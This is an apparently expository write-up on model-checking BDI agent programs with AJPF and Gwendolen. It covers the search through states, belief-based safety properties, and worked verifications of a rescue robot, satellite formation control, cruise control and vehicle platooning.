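| 4 | No | None | Suspended by Hold back | 1 | 4 |

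Java PathFinder would discover the states in this order. From state 0, it first tries the branch with `safe` present. The agent accelerates and reaches state 1. With `safe` present again, the agent accelerates again, and the resulting snapshot is identical to state 1. Java PathFinder detects this, which is known as state matching, and goes back to try state 1 with `safe` absent. The agent drops the belief and brakes, which gives state 2. From there, one branch leads back to state 1 and the other to state 3, where both branches lead to known states. Java PathFinder then returns to state 0 and tries the remaining branch, which gives state 4. Both branches from state 4 also lead to known states, so the search ends.

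The search took ten steps, two from each state.

To test the property, AJPF looks for a run that violates it. It negates the formula, which gives "eventually the last action is accelerate and the agent does not believe `safe`", and converts the result into a Büchi automaton. This is a small machine that reads an infinite run one state at a time and accepts it if the run takes it through a marked state infinitely often. For this formula, it needs two states, of which Violated is the marked one:

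```
Clear    -- accelerate, without the belief safe --> Violated
Clear    -- anything else ------------------------> Clear
Violated -- anything -----------------------------> Violated
```

AJPF moves the automaton and the agent forward together, so the search goes through pairs of an agent state and an automaton state. The automaton can leave Clear only when the last action is accelerate and the agent does not believe `safe`. The last action is accelerate only in state 1, where the agent believes `safe`. The search therefore reaches five pairs, and the automaton state is Clear in all of them. The automaton accepts no run, so the property holds on every run, however long.

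The faulty version of Speed up fails the same check. If `safe` disappears while the agent is waiting and stays absent, the interpreter reaches the second row of the intention and the agent accelerates without the belief. The automaton moves to Violated and stays there, so every continuation of this run is a counterexample.

AJPF prints a counterexample as a list of pairs of state numbers, and the user has to work out from the log what happened in each state. In the manual's example, one agent holds a block and the other a flag, and the false property is that the second agent eventually believes it is holding the block. The counterexample pairs each of seven agent states with the same automaton state, in which the second agent does not have this belief. A user can also record the choices that led to a failure and replay them on the interpreter without the model checker.

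### When the property is checked

A(car, accelerate) stays true from the moment the car accelerates until some agent performs another action, whereas "whenever it accelerates" in English refers only to the moment of acceleration. The result of a check can therefore depend on when in the cycle AJPF evaluates the property.

In the check above, the agent loses its belief and brakes within the same cycle. In Gwendolen's cycle, as Dennis and Farwer describe it, the interpreter deletes the belief in one pass and the agent brakes in the next. If the controller checks the property between the two passes, the last action is still accelerate and the agent no longer believes `safe`. The automaton moves to Violated, and AJPF reports an error even though the agent never accelerated without believing `safe`.

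An interpreter can also hide a real error. Suppose it reads percepts after the agent acts and updates the beliefs before the property is checked. An agent that accelerates without believing `safe` then passes the check if it gains that belief immediately afterwards. Gwendolen avoids this by first turning a percept into an intention to change a belief, then making the change in a later pass. When the property is checked after an action, the belief base is still the one the agent had when it acted.

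Dennis and colleagues let each interpreter's designer decide which points in the reasoning cycle count as new states for the model checker. According to the manual, AJPF by default creates a new state every time an agent completes a reasoning cycle. Users can turn this off, so that AJPF creates a new state only where Java PathFinder has a choice to make, such as which agent goes next. The manual warns that this can leave out states of interest. For instance, an agent may form an intention and carry it out between two checks, so the model checker never detects the intention.

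Dennis and colleagues proved the requirement for the full cruise control agent with four percepts. Given the definition of A, no state they checked can have had accelerate as the last action while the agent lacked the belief `safe`. Checking at other points in the cycle could give a different result for the same seven plans and formula.

### Keeping the number of states down

AJPF needs a lot of computation for each state. In one example from the manual, where a lifting robot and a medical robot work together, the search found 2,055 new states in 14 seconds and executed about 117 million Java instructions, or roughly 57,000 per new state. Dennis and colleagues use three main methods to avoid unnecessary states.

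Dennis and colleagues put parts of the code, such as the code that sets up the agents, in atomic sections, within which Java PathFinder does not backtrack. Otherwise, Java PathFinder would run the setup code many times to try different orders, although the order makes no difference to what the agents do later. The researchers report a significant speed-up from this change alone.

They also mark some fields in the Java objects so that Java PathFinder ignores them when it compares states. If the cruise control agent had a field that counted its reasoning cycles, for example, state 1 after one cycle would differ from state 1 after two. No states would ever match, and the search would not end unless Java PathFinder ignored the counter. But ignoring a field that affects behaviour would merge states that are different and might hide an error. States 3 and 4 in the table differ only in the last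 action, and the agent behaves in the same way from then on. They must stay separate if the property mentions actions, but could be merged if it mentions only beliefs.

AJPF generally checks the property at the end of a whole reasoning cycle instead of after each rule. This can reduce the search, because each check may add branches when the automaton has more than one possible next state.

In 2011, Dennis and colleagues also hoped to run some of the Java code on the normal virtual machine, which is much faster, but their first experiments were inconclusive. The software now runs some classes and methods this way.

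### What the 2011 evaluation found

Dennis and colleagues tested the framework on Gwendolen programs for three kinds of scenario, including the contract net, a standard protocol for sharing out tasks. In their simplified version, a manager asks the other agents in turn whether they can perform a task and accepts the first offer. The researchers checked, with up to six agents and one or two goals, that the manager eventually believes all its goals have been achieved.

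The second was an auction, in which several agents send bids to an auctioneer, who announces the highest bidder as the winner. The property to check was that the agent with the highest bid eventually believes it has won. In more complex versions, agents can form coalitions, so if three agents bid 100, 150 and 200, the first two can pool their money and win with 250. In the most complex version, an agent that loses the auction forms a coalition with an agent it trusts, and stops trusting that agent if they lose again.

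In both scenarios, the number of states grew exponentially as Dennis and colleagues added agents. The checks also took a long time, although even the slow ones explored fewer than 500,000 states.

They then kept the program fixed and varied the property. The program was a contract net with three agents and one goal, *g*, where agent 1 is the manager:

| Property | Meaning | States |
|---|---|---|
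| ◇B(ag1, g) | The manager eventually believes *g* is achieved | 152 |
| ◇P(g) | *g* eventually becomes true in the environment | 106 |
| □(G(ag2, g) → ◇A(ag2, g)) | If agent 2 has the goal *g*, it eventually performs *g* | 281 |
| ◇(G(ag2, g) ∨ G(ag3, g)) | Agent 2 or agent 3 eventually has the goal *g* | 79 |
| ◇(I(ag2, g) ∨ I(ag3, g)) | Agent 2 or agent 3 eventually intends *g* | 79 |
| □(G(ag3, respond(g, ag1)) → ◇(B(ag2, award(g)) ∨ A(ag3, a))) | If agent 3 has the goal of responding to the manager, then eventually agent 2 believes it has the contract or agent 3 performs action *a* | 294 |

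Dennis and colleagues conclude that the number of states depends mainly on the temporal operators, and hardly on whether the property is about beliefs, goals or intentions. They expected this because the automaton treats statements such as B(ag1, g) as yes-or-no conditions. The four "eventually" properties probably need fewer states because AJPF can stop following a run once the required event occurs. With "always", a new obligation can arise at any point, so the search has to continue. The table covers only one small program, so it is weak evidence about larger ones.

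The third scenario repeated the test with two robots and two pieces of garbage that Bordini and colleagues had used for their translators. Dennis and colleagues rewrote the AgentSpeak program in Gwendolen and checked the same property:

| | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak translated into Promela, checked with Spin | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| AgentSpeak translated into Java, checked with Java PathFinder | 236,946 | 18 hours |
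| Gwendolen on the AIL, checked with AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

AJPF explored a tenth as many states as the earlier Java version and ran in half the time, but still took about five hundred times as long as Spin. It processed fewer than one state per second. Dennis and colleagues infer that a general framework is unlikely to be less efficient than a translator for one language, though they acknowledge that the comparison is difficult because Java PathFinder had become much faster in the meantime. Their result still shows that the generality of the AIL was not the main cause of the slowness. They point to the Java PathFinder virtual machine as the cause, and considered replacing it with Spin or another model checker.

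### What a proof takes on trust

Each language has a formal definition of how its agents reason, and its AIL interpreter is supposed to follow that definition. Dennis and colleagues did not prove that any of their interpreters does so. They describe such a proof as a significant task outside the scope of their work. For GOAL, they implemented a variant of the published definition and did not prove that the two are equivalent, though they believed that proving it would not be too difficult.

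Whether a proof from AJPF applies to the running agent depends on which interpreter runs it after the check. Gwendolen was developed together with the AIL, and its programs normally run on the same AIL interpreter that AJPF checks, so the proof still applies to what the program actually does even if that interpreter departs from the language's written definition. A GOAL programmer may well use a different GOAL platform, and the proof applies there only if the two platforms behave the same way. The manual has a chapter on the differences between them.

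Even for Gwendolen, the code that AJPF checks differs slightly from the code that runs in operation. Some methods and classes have alternative versions that run only during model checking, to save time, and a proof assumes that these give the same results as the normal versions. A proof also relies on Java PathFinder, the conversion of the formula into an automaton and the choice of filtered fields. Java PathFinder compares states using a hash, a short number calculated from each state, so in principle it could mistake a new state for one it has already checked. The check also needs an environment written in Java. If the agents will run on several machines, that environment has to imitate the network, because AJPF can only check a single program on one machine.

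### Which languages work, and who maintains the tool

AJPF cannot check programs written for Jason, the AgentSpeak interpreter. A 2008 diagram by Bordini, Dennis and colleagues shows a plan to put AgentSpeak, 3APL, Jadex and METATEM on top of the AIL. By 2011, there were AIL interpreters for Gwendolen, GOAL, SAAPL and ORWELL. Dennis and colleagues described those for AgentSpeak and 3APL as "being developed", and listed support for Jason as future work.

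The list of languages has since become shorter in one respect and longer in another. In April 2026, the MCAPL Project's *mcapl/mcapl* repository on GitHub listed these interpreters and related tools:

- Gwendolen
- EASS, a variant of Gwendolen for agents that control physical systems
- Ethical Gwendolen, another variant
- the AIL version of GOAL
- a "declarative ethical governor", and Juno, which is based on an existing system for ethical reasoning called HERA
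- verification for BDIPython

AgentSpeak, Jason, 3APL, SAAPL and ORWELL do not appear among the available languages. A programmer with an existing Jason program would have to rewrite it in Gwendolen or GOAL, as Dennis and colleagues did with the garbage robots, and the proof would apply only to the rewritten program. The AIL removed the need to write a new translator for each language, but most published work with it uses Gwendolen and its variants.

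Louise Dennis, now at the University of Manchester, is the main developer of the software. She is the only author of its peer-reviewed publication, *The MCAPL Framework including the Agent Infrastructure Layer an Agent Java Pathfinder* (Dennis, 2018), and of the 2024 manual. The repository lists her address for bug reports and is open to contributions from others. In the manual, she credits seven grants from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, with making the work possible. The Autonomy and Verification research group lists publications up to 2024 that use the tool, including one on privacy and data collection.

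The manual accompanies a July 2024 release that includes installation instructions, tutorials and automatic tests that take about fifteen minutes. The release requires Java 8, which dates from 2014, because its bundled copy of Java PathFinder does not work with later versions. Recent versions of Eclipse, a common programming environment, try to build the software with Java 11 and give no clear error message, but the manual explains how to get around this.

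## How can an agent's decisions be verified without a model of the physical world?

Before AJPF can check an agent, somebody has to write a stand-in for the world around it.

Even a small simulation of the physical world causes problems for verification. In her manual, Dennis considers one for two cars on a motorway. Once a car has carried out the "accelerate" command, its speed rises by 1 at each step, and at a speed of 5 it receives the percept `at_speed_limit`. If the simulation and the agents take turns in a fixed order, the system has only one run. Random acceleration would add runs, but every possible decimal number would start its own branch, making the search enormous. More realistic simulations are also harder to write correctly. Dennis and colleagues add that the assumptions end up deep inside the simulation's code, where users and even the modellers may not notice them.

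Researchers can leave the physical world out of the check and verify only what the agent chooses, given what it believes. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) outlines the idea, and Dennis and colleagues work it out in detail for a rescue robot, a group of satellites and a cruise control agent.

### Replacing facts with beliefs

A conventional safety property has the form □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □**B**¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. Likewise, the liveness property ◇good becomes ◇**B** good, so the agent must eventually believe that the good thing has happened. An agent has finitely many choices to check, whereas their effects in the world are typically infinite in number.

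The guarantee covers only the system's decisions, not their effects, so the requirement on the cruise control agent holds even when its distance sensor is faulty.

The exact form of a belief property also matters. Dennis and colleagues read □**B**¬bad as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but the formula requires the agent to always believe that nothing bad is happening. An agent with no information either way satisfies their reading but not the formula. In AJPF, a user can directly write the weaker property, □¬**B** bad, but not □**B**¬bad, because the belief operator applies only to single facts and not to their negations.

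A property about an agent's beliefs can hold trivially. One of the manual's practice properties is that a car never believes it has crashed. This holds however the car drives, because nothing in the program or its environment ever supplies the belief `crash`, and Dennis uses it only to test that the tool is working. The requirement on the cruise control agent is more demanding because it names a belief the agent must hold before it accelerates, so an agent without information can satisfy it only by not accelerating.

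Engineers derive claims about the world in a separate step. Suppose a model checker has proved a property φ of the agent, and engineers have good reason to think that the environment satisfies a condition ψ. If φ and ψ together imply a statement ξ, then ξ holds for the whole system as long as ψ is true. The theorem includes ψ as a formula, so anyone can read and dispute it. The model checking has to be repeated if the agent changes, but new information about the environment affects only ψ and the deduction.

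### Four engines and one boundary

This separation requires a clear boundary between the part that decides and everything else. Dennis and colleagues built their satellite controller from four components:

| Component | Job | Satellite example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical engine | Reads the sensors and runs the feedback controllers | Keeps the satellite on a given path |
| Continuous engine | Does numerical calculations on request | Calculates a path to a place in the formation |
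| Abstraction engine | Turns numbers into facts, and commands into detailed instructions | Turns a low fuel pressure into "thruster x is broken" |
| Reasoning engine | Decides what to do, as a BDI agent | Decides to switch fuel lines |

The physical and continuous engines ran in MATLAB, a numerical computing system. The other two engines were programs written in a variant of Gwendolen and communicated through a set of shared beliefs.

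A ruptured fuel line shows how the components work together. For each thruster, the physical engine reports the pressures on the two incoming fuel lines and the output line, along with the current and the voltage. If the output pressure is below 1, the abstraction engine adds `broken(x)` to the shared beliefs. The reasoning engine receives only this fact and follows its plan for the event, which is to request a change of fuel line. The abstraction engine then sets the valves, records that the thruster now uses its second line, waits, and removes `broken(x)`. If the pressure is still low at the next sensor reading, the abstraction engine adds `broken(x)` again.

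In the satellite program, shared beliefs change only where the abstraction engine's code contains an instruction to add or remove one. Dennis and colleagues could therefore go through the code and list every fact that could ever reach the reasoning engine from its sensors. With this list, they did not need the other three engines for the check.

They made the list by hand and suggest automating the step so that nobody overlooks an input. The proof also does not cover the threshold of 1. If a programmer had reversed the comparison, so that healthy thrusters counted as broken, every theorem about the reasoning engine would still hold.

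### Percepts at random

Each time the agent performs an action, the verification environment's Java code generates a random yes-or-no value for each fact in its list, which determines whether the agent will perceive that fact. AJPF explores both possibilities for each value, so the search covers every possible set of percepts. The cruise control agent has four percepts, which gives 16 possible sets after every action.

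Some of these sets of percepts look absurd, such as the quarter in which the driver is braking and accelerating at once. Dennis and colleagues doubt that these contradictory sets are really unrealistic, because a faulty sensor could report both pedals as pressed. An over-approximation is an environment that allows everything the real world can do and possibly more. A safety property that holds for every set of percepts also holds for the realistic ones, but a violation may come from a situation that could never occur.

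The environment does not link the agent's actions to what it perceives next. A car can accelerate forever without receiving `at_speed_limit`, as it might with a failed engine or speedometer, so most simple liveness properties are false. Dennis therefore recommends conditional properties of the form "if, whenever the agent does X, it eventually believes Y, then ...".

Unlike in the real world, percepts in this environment change only after an action. This restriction keeps the search smaller, and Dennis considers it fairly safe as long as the agent reasons much faster than its actions take effect.

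A plan that waits can break the assumption that percepts change only after actions. In the faulty version of Speed up, the agent waits and then accelerates without checking `safe` again. The hand check found this error because it let `safe` change in every reasoning cycle. Under the assumption, the checker would miss the run in which `safe` disappears during the wait and the car accelerates towards the vehicle in front, unless the wait itself counts as an action or another of the agent's intentions acts in the meantime.

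Users can narrow the environment further, for example by allowing `at_speed_limit` only after the car has accelerated at least once. Dennis warns that such restrictions may exclude behaviour that occurs in reality. A car rolling downhill, for instance, could reach the limit without accelerating.

### A robot looking for a survivor

The simplest complete example in Dennis and colleagues is a robot that searches a collapsed building, represented as a three-by-three grid. The robot's goal is to reach a state in which it can leave. It moves to a square it has not checked, and if it does not detect a human there, it marks the square as empty and picks another. It can leave once it has found the human or marked every square as empty. Its only percept is `human`, which means it detects someone in its own square.

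With `human` present or absent at random, AJPF proved this property:

□(**B** can_leave → (**B** found ∨ **B** area_empty))

In words, whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. AJPF also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has been in each square. For every square *q* in the grid:

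□¬**B** human → ◇**B** at(*q*)

Both properties concern only the robot's beliefs. To conclude that the robot really finds the human, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

- **Correct sensors.** At all times, the robot believes it sees a human if and only if the two are in the same square.
- **Correct movement.** At all times, the robot believes it is in a square if and only if it is there.
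- **A stationary human.** There is one square in which the human always stays.

The conclusion follows by contradiction. Suppose the robot never finds the human. Then it never believes that it sees one, because with correct sensors it would believe this only if the two were together. The second property AJPF proved is that the robot eventually believes it is in each of the nine squares, including the one with the human. Because its movement is correct, it really is in that square at that time, and the human is there too. With correct sensors it must then believe it sees a human, which contradicts the earlier step that it never does. Dennis and colleagues also proved this result from the same formulas with the Logics Workbench, an automatic theorem prover.

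If the human can move, the argument fails. Suppose the human is in the bottom right corner when the robot checks the top left. Before the robot gets to the bottom right, the human crawls to the top left through squares that the robot is not in at the time. The robot eventually marks all nine squares as empty and leaves the human behind. Its sensors and motors work perfectly throughout, and both properties that AJPF proved are true in this run. The proof allows the human to be in any square, but its last step requires the human to stay there.

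A probabilistic model can be more informative when the human moves. In a variant in the manual, the human moves at random between three squares, and the robot starts again if it has checked the whole grid without success. The two miss each other forever in at least one possible run, so "the robot eventually finds the human" is false in AJPF's logic. Dennis exports the states to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which gives the property a probability of 1 because the chance that they keep missing each other falls toward zero as the run continues.

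The assumption of correct movement is briefly false every time the robot's first plan runs, because the plan adds the belief that the robot is in a square before sending the command to move there. If the motors jammed, the robot would keep recording visits to new squares without moving, and the proof about its beliefs would still hold. A more careful program would wait for a position sensor to confirm each move. That program would not satisfy the second property in the random environment, because the confirmation might never arrive, so proving the property would require an extra assumption.

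### Satellites that can lose a thruster

The satellite program, unlike the rescue robot demonstration, came from a project on satellite control, and its programmers wrote it without verification in mind. Satellites in low Earth orbit circle the planet in about 90 minutes and are in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes on each pass, so they have to handle many problems on their own.

In the scenario, satellites take up positions in a line or a square. Each has thrusters along the *x*, *y* and *z* axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch to the other if one ruptures. Dennis and colleagues found four kinds of fact in the abstraction engine's code: the satellite is close to a given position, a given thruster is broken, a given thruster uses a given fuel line, and a plan for reaching a given position is available. The continuous engine generates these plans'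 names as it runs. The reasoning engine never examines the names, so the researchers replaced them all with `plan`.

Even this short list was too long to check in full. There are eight possible positions, including "none". Eight facts about being close to a position, eight about available plans and three about broken thrusters already give 2¹⁹ sets of percepts, more than half a million, after every action. Dennis and colleagues therefore supplied only the facts relevant to one position, the middle of a line. They ran the checks on a dual-core MacBook:

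| Thrusters that may break | What AJPF proved | Facts that may vary | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | If planning and plan execution succeed, the agent eventually believes it is maintaining its position | 2 | 33 | 10 s |
| None | If plan execution succeeds, the agent eventually believes it is in position, or never believes it has a plan | 2 | 33 | 10 s |
| *x* | If planning, plan execution and the change of fuel line succeed, and no break leads to an abort, the agent eventually believes it is maintaining its position | 4 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
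| *x*, *y* and *z* | If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes it is maintaining its position or that it has a broken thruster | 8 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The University of Liverpool (2015) points readers to an archived virtual machine with which they can reproduce the results.

The longest check proved one of the weaker properties, which a satellite would satisfy even if it believed it had a broken thruster and did nothing about it. The property that covers only the *x* thruster does require the agent to recover, but its formula needs more conditions. Adding the conditions for *y* and *z* made the automaton that AJPF builds from the formula too large to construct in a reasonable time, so Dennis and colleagues did not prove that the satellite recovers when any of its three thrusters may break.

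They write the conditions out as formulas. "Planning succeeds" for a position *p*, for example, becomes:

□(**A** query(get_close_to(*p*)) → ◇**B** have_plan(*p*))

One assumption is that whenever the agent requests a plan to reach *p*, it eventually believes it has one. The other, "plan execution succeeds", is that whenever the agent carries out a plan, it eventually believes it has reached *p*. Separate analysis of the continuous and physical engines can support both assumptions. To conclude that the satellite is in position, engineers also have to show that its sensors report its position correctly.

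The assumption about aborts is different. Formally, it requires that once the agent believes a thruster is broken, it never believes that it has aborted because of thruster failure. The agent's own plans add the belief `aborted`, although Dennis and colleagues present this as an assumption about the environment. The assumption therefore excludes every run in which the agent decides to give up, rightly or wrongly, so the check would miss a programming error that made the satellite abort too readily.

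### Errors that tests had missed

Before the formal checks, the researchers had tested the satellite software in simulation and on physical satellite models in a laboratory. In the simulation, a "gremlin" agent introduced hardware faults at chosen points, and in the laboratory, people pushed the satellites off course by hand. The researchers believed the system was working.

Model checking then showed that the program lacked plans for some situations in which information changes quickly. In one, the agent has already aborted the satellite's manoeuvre when it learns that another thruster has broken. In another, the agent has repaired a thruster and then receives a new report that it is broken. The researchers added plans for these cases. For example, the agent now aborts the manoeuvre if a repaired thruster fails again.

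Some errors found with an environment that supplies facts at random may not matter, because they depend on situations that never occur in orbit, but the case of the repaired thruster clearly could occur. The abstraction engine removes `broken(x)` after every change of fuel line, whether or not the change worked, and restores it if the next reading still shows low pressure. Any rupture that the second line does not fix will therefore make the thruster appear repaired and then broken again.

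Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe another error in the satellite program. After a fuel leak pushes a satellite off its path, the agent has to fix the thruster and calculate a new path. If a message asking it to move to a different position arrives while it is doing this, the satellite could try to go to two places at once. The researchers found the error when they tried and failed to prove that the satellite would always eventually get back on its path.

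These errors are good evidence for the method, because the program was not a teaching example and had already passed tests. However, they are only a few errors in one program, and the researchers do not compare model checking with more systematic testing.

### From one agent to a group

Dennis and colleagues use assume-guarantee reasoning to avoid checking every combination of several agents' states. A verifier checks each agent separately under written assumptions about the others, then shows that the other agents' properties make those assumptions true.

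In their simplest example, a second robot lifts rubble off the human that the first has found. AJPF checks each robot with random percepts and random messages. This yields two properties, and an assumption about the radio link connects them:

1. Whenever the searcher believes it has found the human, it eventually believes it has sent a message to the lifter.
2. Every message that the searcher believes it has sent eventually reaches the lifter. This is the assumption.
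3. Whenever the lifter receives such a message, it eventually believes that the human is free.

Together, these imply that whenever the searcher believes it has found the human, the lifter eventually believes that the human is free. The Logics Workbench proved this implication, and the model checker did not have to run both robots at once.

The lifter in this example believes the human is free once it has moved some rubble, without checking. Dennis and colleagues also wrote a version that keeps lifting until its sensors report that the human is clear. For this more careful version, AJPF could prove only that the lifter eventually intends to free the human or believes that it has done so. To prove that it eventually believes the human is free, they had to assume that whenever it intends to free the human, it eventually believes the rubble is clear.

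The satellite example follows the same pattern, with a leader and four followers. The leader has no sensors and receives only messages, which the researchers listed by reading the followers' code. They assumed that whenever the leader tells a follower to take a position, the leader eventually receives confirmation that the follower is maintaining it. Under this assumption, AJPF explored 1,381 states in 18 minutes and proved that the leader eventually believes the satellites have formed a line. It also proved that the leader never believes it has given one satellite two positions.

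AJPF also proved that a follower reports that it is maintaining its position only if it believes this, and that it eventually sends the report if planning and plan execution succeed. Each check took less than four minutes and 472 states. One such leader and four such followers could together have up to roughly 70 trillion states.

The results for the group are more limited than those for a single satellite. Dennis and colleagues left out thruster failures to keep the checks manageable, and they report follower checks only for the middle position in a line. Extending those checks to the other positions assumes that the plans work the same way in every position.

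The list of messages is also complete only if every agent in the system runs code that the researchers have read. They state that they did not consider unknown agents, corrupted messages or malicious agents that send conflicting messages. The follower's published plan for accepting a position adopts the first one it receives, without checking who sent it, and ignores any later ones. A false message from an outsider that arrived before the leader's could plausibly put a satellite in the wrong place, even though every property that AJPF proved about that satellite would remain true.

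### A sound decision on a false belief

The main objection to this method is that a system can satisfy the theorem and still kill someone. If a car accelerates because a faulty sensor reported `safe`, its decision is correct by the standard of the proof, even if the car then hits someone.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that the decision-making part should be verified by checking properties of the agent's beliefs. Nobody can model the real world precisely, so a proof about real effects would depend on an imperfect model. They also argue that knowingly choosing a dangerous option differs from choosing one by mistake, and that the difference matters, particularly to the public.

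They compare the agent to a human being. A person is judged to behave safely if they take into account all the information they have and competently choose the safest option they can see. When regulators certify an aircraft, they usually assume that the pilot will try to keep it safe and do not analyse the pilot's decisions. With a BDI agent, regulators could check that it tries to keep the aircraft safe instead of assuming it. Other methods, such as testing the sensors, would have to check separately whether the agent's beliefs are accurate.

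This division of labour is convincing. An engineer can see from the rescue robot's theorem which conditions to test: the sensors, the motors and whether survivors stay where they are. A proof based on a detailed simulation might have hidden the assumption about survivors in the code that places the human on the grid.

The claim that the agent never *knowingly* chooses danger is harder to accept. Fisher, Dennis and Webster express it as a general principle:

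**B**(φ → ◇bad) → ¬**I** φ

One might want to verify that an agent does not intend φ if it believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad. But AJPF's belief operator accepts only single facts, and the cruise control agent has no beliefs about the consequences of accelerating. Its programmer worked out those consequences in advance and reduced them to the fact `safe`. AJPF proves that the agent never accelerates without this fact in its belief base. This is useful to know, but we learn little from it about whether the agent understands the danger.

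The comparison with a human driver has a similar gap. A competent driver who sees the speedometer stuck at zero on a motorway stops trusting it, but a BDI agent does so only if its programmer has written a plan for that case. An agent can satisfy all the properties in this section while believing every reading. A verifier could require the agent to notice contradictory readings, which the random environment would often produce. The agent would still miss a sensor whose readings are wrong but consistent.

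Dennis and colleagues would like to replace the assumption of perfect sensors with a probability. Their example of a future theorem assumes that sensor data and actions are both 98% reliable, and concludes that in 97% of cases the agent never comes to believe that it is in a bad state. Such a theorem would describe real sensors better, but it would still only describe the agent's beliefs. To estimate how often accidents happen, engineers would also need to know how often the agent is in a bad state without believing that it is.

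## What was proved about cars, aircraft and robots?

Loos and colleagues had already proved that cars following certain control rules do not collide, using KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Dennis and colleagues wrote the cruise control agent to follow the same rules and used AJPF to check that it does. The belief `safe` connects the two proofs, so their combined result depends on where that belief comes from.

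### Cruise control

In the KeYmaera model, a car chooses an acceleration, moves for at most ε seconds, then chooses again. The car in front may do anything between accelerating at the maximum rate *A* and braking at the maximum rate *B*. The car behind has three options:

- It may always brake, at a rate between *b* and *B*.
- It may choose any acceleration, up to *A*, if a condition called Safe holds.
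- It may stay still if it has stopped.

Safe compares the places where the two cars would come to rest in the worst case. Let the car behind be at position *x* with speed *v*, and the car in front at position *y* with speed *w*. In the worst case, the car behind accelerates at *A* for the full ε seconds and then brakes only at *b*, while the car in front brakes at *B* immediately. The car behind covers εv + Aε²/2 metres before it starts braking, and (v + Aε)²/(2b) metres while braking. Collecting the terms gives the condition:

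x + v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) < y + w²/(2B)

The formula that Dennis and colleagues print lacks the term εv, the distance the car covers at its current speed before it can react. This is probably a copying error. If both cars travel at 30 m/s and brake at 6 m/s², the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², and ε is half a second, the full formula requires a gap of about 20 metres and the printed one about 33 centimetres. Dennis and colleagues also tested their agent in a Java environment that calculated `safe` from this condition. AJPF would report the same success with either formula, because the check replaces the calculation with a random yes or no.

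The combined argument has three steps:

1. Whenever the agent accelerates, it believes `safe`. AJPF proved this.
2. Whenever the agent believes `safe`, the condition Safe is true. This is an assumption.
3. The agent therefore accelerates only when Safe is true, as the KeYmaera rules require.

Dennis and colleagues assume that the software calculates `safe` correctly. This assumption holds only if the measured positions and speeds are accurate, the car's brakes achieve at least *b*, and the car in front cannot brake harder than *B*. The belief must also be recent, so the time ε must cover the measurement, the calculation, the agent's reasoning cycles and the car's response. AJPF has no clock, so an engineer has to measure this delay separately. In the example above, increasing the delay from half a second to one second raises the required gap from 20 to 41 metres.

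The KeYmaera rules also require the car to brake if it is moving and Safe is false, which the AJPF property does not cover. The agent's Brake plan is triggered only when the agent loses the belief `safe`. If the agent is switched on when the car is already too close, it never had that belief and can't lose it, so it selects Hold back and waits without braking. This satisfies the property AJPF proved but breaks the KeYmaera rules. To join the two proofs completely, a verifier would also have to prove that the agent brakes whenever it doesn't believe `safe`, and would probably have to add a plan or assume a safe start.

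Dennis and colleagues also verified an agent that changes lanes. It follows the British Highway Code by keeping to the leftmost lane and overtaking on the right. It can receive seven facts from its sensors, such as `safe_left`, `safe_right` and `car_ahead_in_lane`. AJPF proved that the car moves right only if it believes `safe_right` and left only if it believes `safe_left`. The programmers expected the warning about a car ahead to arrive before the agent had to slow down, but the check let the facts arrive in any order.

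Both checks were meant to show that an agent with goals and traffic manners still stays within the limits in the KeYmaera proof. They do this well for acceleration and lane changes. The lane-change property would also hold for a car that never overtakes or always stays in the right-hand lane.

### Vehicle platoons

In a platoon, a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow automatically, about five metres apart. The platoon's safety depends on several agents and on how long their actions take, so AJPF could not check the whole system. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), Kamali, Dennis and colleagues split the verification between AJPF and Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks.

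To join in front of a vehicle X, a vehicle goes through these steps:

1. It asks the leader for the position.
2. If the platoon has not reached its maximum length, the leader tells X to open a gap of about 17 metres.
3. When X reports that the gap is ready, the leader sends its agreement.
4. The driver of the joining vehicle changes lane by hand, and the agent then switches on automatic speed control.
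5. Within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead, the agent switches on automatic steering and informs the leader.
6. The leader tells X to close the gap and confirms that the vehicle has joined.

To leave, a vehicle asks for permission, increases its distance from the vehicle ahead, returns control to the driver, changes lane and informs the leader.

Kamali and colleagues used AJPF to check the Gwendolen program of a following vehicle for every combination of incoming messages and sensor reports. One requirement is that a vehicle must not start changing lane until it has the leader's agreement. The property they report checking looks weaker: if a vehicle always has the goal of joining and never believes it has an agreement, it never changes lane. It does not cover runs in which a vehicle changes lane too early and receives the agreement later.

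The random environment largely closes this gap. If the agent could change lane before the agreement arrived, another run would be identical up to the lane change, but the agreement would never arrive. That run would violate the weaker formula as long as the agent kept its goal, and AJPF would find it. The check took around 12 hours. AJPF also proved that the vehicle never switches on automatic steering if it never believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead, and that the vehicle eventually starts changing lane if it has asked to join and the agreement arrives.

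None of this shows that a gap exists when the vehicle changes lane, so Kamali and colleagues modelled a leader and three other vehicles in Uppaal. They proved that whenever a vehicle has received an agreement, the vehicle that had to make room has already done so. Together with the AJPF result, this means a vehicle starts to change lane only after the platoon has made room for it. The Uppaal checks took less than three seconds.

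The theorem that connects the two tools rests on three replacements:

| Part of the system | In the AJPF check | In the Uppaal check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The actual program | An automaton that only sends and receives messages and commands |
| Vehicle | An automaton without clocks | An automaton with clocks |
| Communication | An automaton without clocks | An automaton with clocks |

Removing the clocks is safe for the properties in question because the agent then faces more situations than it would in reality. For example, a message that must arrive within three seconds may instead arrive at any time. The theorem also requires that no property mixes time and belief, so it can't cover a requirement such as "within five seconds of a fault, the agent believes that there is a fault".

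Replacing the agent with an automaton is harder to justify. Kamali and colleagues drew the automaton by hand. They removed all beliefs, goals and plans, and kept five groups of states: idle, joining, leaving, changing the spacing and switching the steering. The theorem assumes that the automaton interacts with the rest of the system exactly as the program does. To support this assumption, they wrote formulas that describe the order of events in the automaton and used AJPF to verify them on the agent's code.

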